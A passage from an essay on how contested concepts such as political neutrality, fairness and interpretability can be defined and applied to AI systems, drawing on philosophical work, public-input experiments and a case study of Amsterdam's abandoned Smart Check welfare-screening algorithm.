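| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users the same way |
| | Reflective neutrality | Reflecting each user's own outlook |
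| | System transparency | Publishing how the system works and where it leans |
| Many systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering models with different leanings |

This is more useful to a developer than a demand for neutrality alone, and different techniques suit different questions. For example, a model might decline to tell someone which senator to vote for but explain several views on abortion.

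The eight techniques approximate different versions of neutrality, so a developer who chooses a technique is also choosing a version. Refusing to answer is one technique, but OpenAI and Anthropic both count unjustified refusals against a model. Reflecting each user's outlook would increase the slant that the Princeton researchers measured. A market with a Republican-leaning Grok and a Democratic-leaning GPT has some diversity, but an agency that took the order's second principle literally could buy neither model.

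### Good reasons that some people reject

Some philosophers think there is a fact about which concept is better, whatever people want. Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering*, hold that concepts should be designed for their *normative functions*. A concept has such a function if using it has an effect, such as a fairer outcome or a better understanding of something, that gives people good reason to have the concept. Precision and consistency aren't enough. If a more consistent concept of a person allowed infanticide, its consistency would hardly be a reason to adopt it.

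Köhler and Veluwenkamp are responding to Matthieu Queloz, who thinks a concept should serve concerns that its users have and would endorse on reflection. They imagine a community whose concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples, although there are decisive reasons to include them. Some members have concerns that the change would undermine, and they would still endorse those concerns on reflection. Queloz's approach offers those members no reason for the change that they could accept. Köhler and Veluwenkamp think the community should change the concept anyway, because people with a corrupt outlook may fail to see good reasons.

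A good reason doesn't stop being good when someone rejects it. But in the example, the reasons are decisive only by stipulation. In the dispute over "woke AI", each side thinks it has decisive reasons that the other side fails to see. The theory explains what would make one concept better, but not who may choose it for everyone else.

Köhler and Veluwenkamp grant that revising a concept might violate the rights of people who oppose the change, and they think political philosophy matters to conceptual engineering in practice. Political philosophers often separate the merits of a rule from the authority to impose it. For example, people obey a law because an elected legislature passed it, even if they think the law is mistaken. Wachter and colleagues relied on the same distinction when they reserved legal thresholds for courts, legislators and regulators. A president has an electoral mandate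 that an AI company lacks, but the order covers only what the government buys, so the company's definition of bias usually prevails for everyone else.

### Should anyone redefine political words?

Flanigan and Davis (2022), in *Plain Language Politics*, a draft paper, think that reformers should mostly leave political words alone. One of their examples is Jamie, who tells people that buying a house is racist because it does nothing to undermine structural racism. They make three objections to such redefinitions:

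- They are counterproductive. People resist ideas that they associate with the other party, and they become defensive when a new definition makes them blameworthy.
- They are inegalitarian, because they favour the way educated elites speak and penalize everyone else.
- They are disrespectful, because they deny the authority of people who use the word differently.

Flanigan and Davis recommend that reformers argue in words that both sides understand the same way. Defenders of redefinition can reply that these shared meanings are themselves products of injustice, as the old concept of marriage was. Haslanger points out that the concept of a family has changed, partly because social movements pressed for the change. Flanigan and Davis admit that plain language may preserve some injustices of the status quo, but they think words usually follow social change instead of causing it. Their evidence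 that redefinition causes a backlash comes mostly from general research on partisanship, which makes the prediction plausible but doesn't test it on redefined words.

In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe and ProPublica could not agree on whether the tool was "biased", but both could have accepted a plain statement of its error rates. Such a statement would have helped, but it would not have settled which fairness criterion to use. A court that uses the scores has to accept some disparity, whatever people call it.

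Others object that changing people's concepts without asking them is paternalistic. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, compares some conceptual engineers to a doctor who wants a patient to have an operation. The doctor says that the chance of survival is 99%, but could have mentioned the 1% chance of death and openly recommended surgery. The patient could reasonably feel that the doctor had taken too much control over the decision. Kitsik sees the same problem when engineers try to improve people's thinking by shaping their concepts without consulting them, even though they could have used open persuasion.

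This description fits a developer who makes half the nurses in a model's stories male, hoping to change how readers picture nurses. Readers of the stories may never learn that anyone intervened, whereas a philosopher who proposes a new definition has to publish it.

Neil Levy replies that nudges often give people reasons. The doctor's phrasing is an implicit recommendation, which is worth taking seriously coming from a doctor. Kitsik answers that the patient may still object to how the doctor gave it, but regards this objection as one consideration among others. Judges withhold misleading evidence from jurors without consulting them, and may be justified in doing so.

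A developer can also point out that leaving the model's portrayal of nurses unchanged would influence readers too, particularly if the model exaggerates the real proportion of women. Once the developer knows this, keeping the default is a choice. Telling users about the adjustment would answer much of Kitsik's objection. The executive order's exception for judgments that users can easily discover is based on a similar idea, though few people will read a system prompt.

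### Asking the public

If no expert or company has the authority to choose, perhaps the public should. Several studies have asked people which definition of fairness they prefer:

- In 2019 Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause showed online participants pairs of imaginary algorithms, with predictions and outcomes for a few people, and asked which was more discriminatory. Demographic parity matched most participants' answers best, for both criminal risk and skin cancer.
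- In the same year Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked how to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. People tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates over splitting it equally or giving it all to the safer applicant.
- In 2020 Galen Harrison and colleagues asked 502 people about imperfect models for bail decisions. The participants leaned towards equal false positive rates over equal accuracy.

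The answers differ partly because the studies offered different options. The first study's result is also awkward, because demographic parity can require a health service to skip tests that patients need. Participants may have endorsed skipping those tests, or they may have compared the numbers of "yes" decisions because those were easiest to see. A survey about fairness therefore has its own problem of construct validity. All three studies used hypothetical cases, so the answers didn't decide how any real system worked.

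In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues built an algorithm with a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food to organizations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each compared possible deliveries, and a program used their choices to model each person's priorities. For each new donation, the algorithm counted each model's prediction as a vote on where the food should go. When tested on past donations, it would have sent more food to poorer areas than the charity's staff had, without making volunteers drive further. The participants disagreed about how to weigh need against distance, but voting let the charity act without first agreeing on one definition of fairness. This was easier because the participants knew the work and had a manageable number of factors to weigh.

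In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write the principles for training a language model. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, and turned those with broad support into a "public constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list. The public constitution put more emphasis than Anthropic's list on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people.

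The researchers then trained one small model on each list. The two models were about equally capable and reflected similar political views, but the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of stereotypes about nine social characteristics. The effect on Anthropic's products was modest. In 2024 the company added a principle on disability rights from the public list to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI ran a related exercise in 2025, comparing the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its rules for model behavior, and changed some of the rules. In both projects, the companies decided how to use the participants' advice.

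The 2023 project also had a rule to leave out statements that divided the participants. One such statement was that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Nearly everyone could support impartiality as a general principle, but the vote didn't determine what an impartial answer to a question about the border would be.

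## What can be done when the two demands conflict?

Contributors to Anthropic's constitution could agree on impartiality because none of them had to apply it to a hard case. A developer who has to apply a concept may find that the version people want can't be computed. The developer then has six options: redesign the definition, weaken it, split it into narrower ones, let a model learn the concept from examples, leave the judgment to people or institutions, or not build the system.

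### Redesigning or weakening the definition

Redesigning a definition makes sense when the conflict comes from how it is written rather than from what people want it to do. Beigang's matched groups are one such attempt. The new definition may, however, miss the injustice that made people want one. A developer can guard against this by writing down a few clear cases of that injustice beforehand and checking that they are still unfair under the new definition.

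Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, propose choosing a metric in two steps. They distinguish a concept from its *conceptions*, which are more specific interpretations of it. Procedural justice and retributive justice, for example, are conceptions of justice. The developer first chooses a conception by asking what the concept is for in this setting, and then looks for a metric that captures it. They cite simulations by Lydia Liu and colleagues of a lender that had to approve loans for equal shares of two groups, a requirement known as demographic parity. In many runs, so many borrowers in the disadvantaged group defaulted that the extra lending did the group more harm than good. If the purpose of fairness in lending is to leave borrowers better off, demographic parity is a poor metric for it in those cases. Separating the two steps also helps a critic see whether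 to dispute the purpose or the metric.

Weakening keeps the concept but demands less. It suits cases where data or computing power is scarce and a partial guarantee is still worth having, such as a minimum accuracy for small groups or a larger ε for the census. The people the concept protects lose some of that protection, so the developer ought to publish how much is left. A criterion has become too weak when almost anything satisfies it. A quick check is to test it on an obviously bad model, such as a lottery, which Spanning and equalized odds together do not rule out.

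### Splitting "interpretability"

Sometimes one word covers so many requirements that no single definition could satisfy everyone who uses it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Some wanted interpretability so they could trust a model or check it for discrimination, while others hoped to discover causes, predict how a model would behave in new conditions or give a human decision-maker more information.

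Lipton thinks these demands arise when accuracy on test data doesn't measure everything people care about. For example, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could wait, those patients would have received less care and the prediction would have become false. Testing the model on more of the same records would not have revealed the danger.

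Researchers also disagree about which properties make a model interpretable. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency from explanations that come after the fact:

- *Simulatability*: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can understand.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training method, for instance because they can prove that it always arrives at the same solution.
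- *Post-hoc explanation*: people get useful information about a prediction, such as a similar past case, without learning how the model produced it.

A model can have some of these properties and lack others. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians understand very well how to train one, but nobody could work through one with 50,000 inputs by hand. A small neural network may be easier to work through, although mathematicians understand its training less well. Even a single weight can mislead, since vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age. Human experts have none of the three kinds of transparency, yet they explain their decisions all the time. A law that let courts use only interpretable models could therefore permit or exclude the same model, depending on which property the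 judge had in mind.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) recommends talking about the aims instead. Interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. People who treat the lack of it as the problem have already settled on one solution and may overlook others. Obermeyer's team, for example, found the bias in Optum's program by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses, without an explanation of how it worked inside. Under Krishnan's approach, a developer might match aims and requirements like this:

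| Aim | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Avoiding discrimination | Error rates for each group |
| Combining a doctor's judgment with the model's | A measure of uncertainty for each prediction |
| Letting an applicant contest a refusal | Reasons that the applicant can check and correct |
| Using a model in a new hospital | Tests on that hospital's patients |

Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a similar approach to medicine. For Grote, a model's opacity matters because it can make it harder to ensure that the model works beyond its training data and to help doctors and machines make good decisions together. A hospital might achieve the first through extensive testing and still need some form of explanation for the second.

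Tim Räz thinks the word "interpretable" can be clarified without being replaced. In a 2024 paper, Räz starts from models that nearly everyone calls interpretable and asks what makes them easy to understand. In a regression, a reader can see how much the prediction changes when one input changes. In a decision tree, which asks a series of questions, a reader can follow one person's path from the first question to the result. These are different kinds of understanding, but each is clear enough. Räz's approach helps a developer say which kind a model offers. It doesn't help much in deciding whether a court or a hospital needs that kind, and Krishnan's approach is stronger there.

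A vague word can also be worth keeping. Grote and Huang point out that a shared term can hold a research field together even if its members define it differently, as "fairness" does for people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences. If researchers gave up "interpretability", those who study short lists of rules might stop following work on explaining neural networks. A general word can also make a legal duty harder to evade. The EU's AI Act will require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. If the Act listed four properties instead, a company could provide all four and withhold a fifth that turned out to matter.

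The objection is a good reason to keep the word in laws and as the name of a field, but developers and regulators still need the specific requirements when they assess a model. Splitting the word into requirements has gone wrong if a company reports only the requirement it does best on, or if a model meets every requirement and the people affected still have their original complaint.

Fairness audits can be split by aim too. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), separates three questions that a single measure of the gap between groups does not distinguish: whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, whether it remains when people with the same relevant qualifications are compared, and whether the model reaches its predictions differently for different groups. A model could do the last of these even if women and men had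 equal approval rates, for instance by raising women's scores because of one feature and lowering them by the same amount because of another.

To detect this, an auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's prediction, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If it does better than chance, the groups differ in how the first model arrives at its results. But this could be because the groups differ in a legitimate qualification, such as years of experience, so someone still has to decide which features are legitimate.

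### Leaving the judgment to a model or to people

If people can recognize cases of a concept but can't define it, a developer can train a model on their verdicts. This is much cheaper than human review, but nobody can state the standard, so a person who objects to a verdict has no rule to cite. The clearest sign of failure is inconsistency. For example, language models acting as judges changed their verdicts after the policy was reworded, even though its meaning stayed the same.

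Other concepts call for judgment that people shouldn't hand to a model at all. In 2019 Andrew Selbst and four colleagues described what they called the *formalism trap*, the mistake of expecting mathematics to capture the full meaning of a concept like fairness. They gave three reasons why it can't:

- Fairness can be procedural. A company might dismiss equal shares of every group and still treat one employee unfairly by refusing to hear her side.
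- It depends on context. An age limit may be fair for firefighters and unfair for librarians.
- It is contestable. People go on arguing about what fairness requires, while software applies whichever answer its developers chose.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks the usual criteria also cover too little of the problem. Green calls the standard method *formal algorithmic fairness* because it examines one decision in isolation. Suppose a court had a perfect version of COMPAS. It would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity. But because black defendants in the Broward data reoffended more often than white defendants, it would label a larger share of black defendants high risk, and the court would probably jail them more often. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination. On this view, using the perfect tool would punish black communities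 for conditions that others imposed on them.

Under Green's alternative, *substantive algorithmic fairness*, reformers first ask whether the difference between the groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual criteria are good enough. Otherwise, reformers should look at what happens before and after the decision.

Before a defendant's risk is assessed, better access to education, welfare and affordable housing can reduce crime, and so could narrow the gap in risk between groups. After the assessment, governments can make a high score less damaging. Some American jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no rise in reoffending. Others give high-risk defendants practical support. Reformers ask whether an algorithm would help only after considering these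 measures. An algorithm might, for instance, find people entitled to have their criminal records cleared.

Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility theorems. Reforms that made the base rates equal would be one, since equal base rates are an exception to the theorems. Reducing the penalty for a high score doesn't change the arithmetic. If a high score led to help with housing instead of jail, the harmful error would be giving a low score to someone in need, and those errors could still fall unequally on the two groups. That would be a far less serious injustice than wrongful detention. But judges have to decide cases before reforms such as better schools take effect, so they still need some standard.

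A court can use one standard for today's decisions while the government works on the conditions that lead to them. In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, Sahlgren draws on political philosophers' distinction between *ideal theory*, which describes a just society, and *nonideal theory*, which concerns what to do in an unjust one. Sahlgren argues that ideal and nonideal approaches to fair machine learning answer different questions and can complement each other.

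Designers can also build some facts about social structure into a model. Ferrara's thesis covers networks and rankings, where what happens to one person depends on others. A navigation app might find everyone the fastest route but reduce passing trade for the shops in one neighbourhood. Checking each driver separately would miss this, but a designer could add the effect on shops to the app's objective. But changing a model in this way could not settle whether courts should detain people for what they might do.

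Rediet Abebe and colleagues defended formalization in a 2020 paper on how computing can contribute to social change. A program needs explicit inputs and goals, so an agency automating a decision has to write down its aims. Others can then object to choices that used to be hidden in everyday practice. Abebe and colleagues also recognized that writing a rule down can narrow the debate about it.

Selbst and colleagues are right that a formula doesn't settle what fairness means, but decisions should still be measured. Although people can listen to an unexpected excuse, their mistakes stay hidden unless someone compares their decisions in similar cases. One sensible division of labour, based on conditional demographic disparity, is for a computer to calculate the disparity and a judge to interpret it.

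Grote and Huang argue that a concept no computer can apply may still help the person making a decision to see the limits of a model. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity is an example. A university can't work out from its admissions data how each applicant would have done with better schooling, but staff who understand Rawls's idea will know to look for evidence of how unequal schooling has affected applicants.

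A concept that counts equally against every possible model gives nobody a reason to reject a particular one. A concept is more useful if it points to a specific omission that someone can investigate.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair model before it gave up. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Officials conducting an investigation could demand bank records or turn up unannounced at an applicant's home, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

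Officials knew the dangers from a national scandal, to which an algorithm had contributed, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city also made it interpretable in Lipton's second sense by choosing an *explainable boosting machine*. This kind of model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised an applicant's score.

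The city then had to choose a fairness criterion. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it chose to equalize the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Its reason was that groups should bear the burden of needless investigations equally. The choice mattered, as the figures for the first model show:

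| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications didn't need investigation, they were 70% more likely. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, so a city that cared most about the reliability of flags would have concluded that the model disadvantaged Dutch people.

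The false positive share can also be misleading, because it equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that doesn't need investigation. If 90% of a group's applications contained serious errors, the city could investigate the entire group, including every sound application, and the false positive share would be only 10%.

In its first test, in 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city responded by *reweighting* the training data, making some records count more than others. As an invented example, suppose past investigators had marked 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. The city could count each marked Western applicant as 1.25 people and each marked non-Western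 applicant as 0.83. For unmarked applicants, it would swap the two weights. Half of each group would then be marked in the reweighted data.

On the test data, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. The theorems rule out full equality on every measure, but a more accurate model can sometimes reduce several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

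Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables but opposed the whole project. In March 2022 it wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council might have opposed the project even with better safeguards. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition to it.

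The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the official description, *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. The description also stated that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process did and was better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

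The pilot supported neither claim. Smart Check flagged more applicants than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking out those who needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Nobody has established why the model flagged too many applicants or why there was a change in who was wrongly flagged. The training data may explain the excess, because more than half of the 3,400 past investigations in it were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of applicants flagged. But the high share of "investigation-worthy" labels doesn't explain the change in who was wrongly flagged.

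Some of the 22% gap could have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. Ferrara recommends that auditors report a test like this instead of a ratio alone.

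The project manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not be sure Smart Check wasn't discriminating. The team wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and later said that such a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

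Screening went back to the caseworkers. When the city tested the first model, it had also measured the caseworkers' decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model disadvantaged in the pilot. This part of the story fits Abebe and colleagues' argument well, because the city discovered the caseworkers' bias while looking for a standard to judge a program by. But the city has since postponed a promised report on human bias several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city was also making a decision by returning to a process with a known bias.

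### When not to build

Angelina Wang and three colleagues make a general case against systems like this in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and using those predictions to make decisions about them. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight important systems to study, including COMPAS. They found that the same objections applied to all eight, and that redesigning the systems would not easily answer them. The outcome a system predicts often differs from what the decision-maker cares about. The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge. Individual lives are hard to predict. Technical corrections don't remove the differences in performance between groups, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation was supposed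 to save.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it. They picked the eight systems for their importance, so the study can't establish that every predictive system fails. Smart Check is also a borderline case, because it estimated what an investigator would find in an already submitted application. But its problems closely match the objections about targets, training data and unequal performance.

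Refusing to build a model can also do harm, because the old process continues and may be worse. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. One answer is that a program can apply the same mistake to every applicant, whereas caseworkers make different ones. Another is that Smart Check was supposed to improve on the old process, and a city needs some evidence of improvement before it subjects people to a new system. The city should still correct its caseworkers' mistakes. If it cancels a model and then stops measuring those mistakes, it avoids criticism but doesn't help applicants.

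A city can also build a different kind of algorithm. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, suggested one to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. It would also make mistakes, but someone flagged wrongly would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated. Green recommends changes like this, which reduce the harm caused by bad predictions.

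### Finding the condition that failed

The right response depends on why a computer can't apply the concept. Six questions correspond to the six conditions for implementing a concept, and a seventh asks whether the system is worth having:

| Question | Response if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Can anyone state exactly what the concept requires? | Split it by aim, or let a model learn it if people agree about most cases |
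| 2. Can all its parts be true together? | Redesign it, or have an accountable institution choose which part to give up |
| 3. Do the data measure the right thing? | Find a better measure, or leave the judgment to people |
| 4. Are there enough data on each group? | Collect more, or weaken the requirement and publish what the test could miss |
| 5. Can a computer check it in a reasonable time? | Use an approximate method or check fewer groups |
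| 6. Does the measure still work once people rely on it? | Add independent checks, and withdraw the system if they fail |
| 7. Is the system better than what it would replace? | Don't build it |

In Amsterdam, the fairness criterion raised no problem under the first question because it was an exact formula, but the label that the model predicted did, because the city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The city could have split the label into, say, missing documents, honest mistakes and suspected fraud. The second question caused less trouble because the city tried to equalize only one measure, though it accepted a larger gap in another.

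The third question revealed the most serious problem. The city had outcomes only for people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, so the model learned partly from those officials' suspicions. A random sample of applicants would have been more reliable. But if the Participation Council was right that 3% of applications were fraudulent, a random sample of 3,400 would contain only about 100 cases of fraud. The program was meant to spare people who had committed no fraud from investigation, but training it on this sample would have required the city to investigate some 3,300 of them.

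On the fourth question, 1,600 applications were enough for a rough comparison of men and women, but too few to check smaller groups. De Zwart had warned that the reweighted model could still mistreat migrant women, particularly in certain neighbourhoods. The fifth question was not a problem for a model with 15 features, but the sixth was a problem because the equality that reweighting produced on old applications disappeared on new ones.

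The seventh question is hard to answer for fairness. Lighthouse Reports states that Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was nothing to compare it with, but according to the Pulitzer Center account, a person reviewed the same applications. The answer for effectiveness was clear, because Smart Check sent more people to be investigated and was no better than a caseworker at choosing them. That was reason enough to stop, even if it had treated every group alike.
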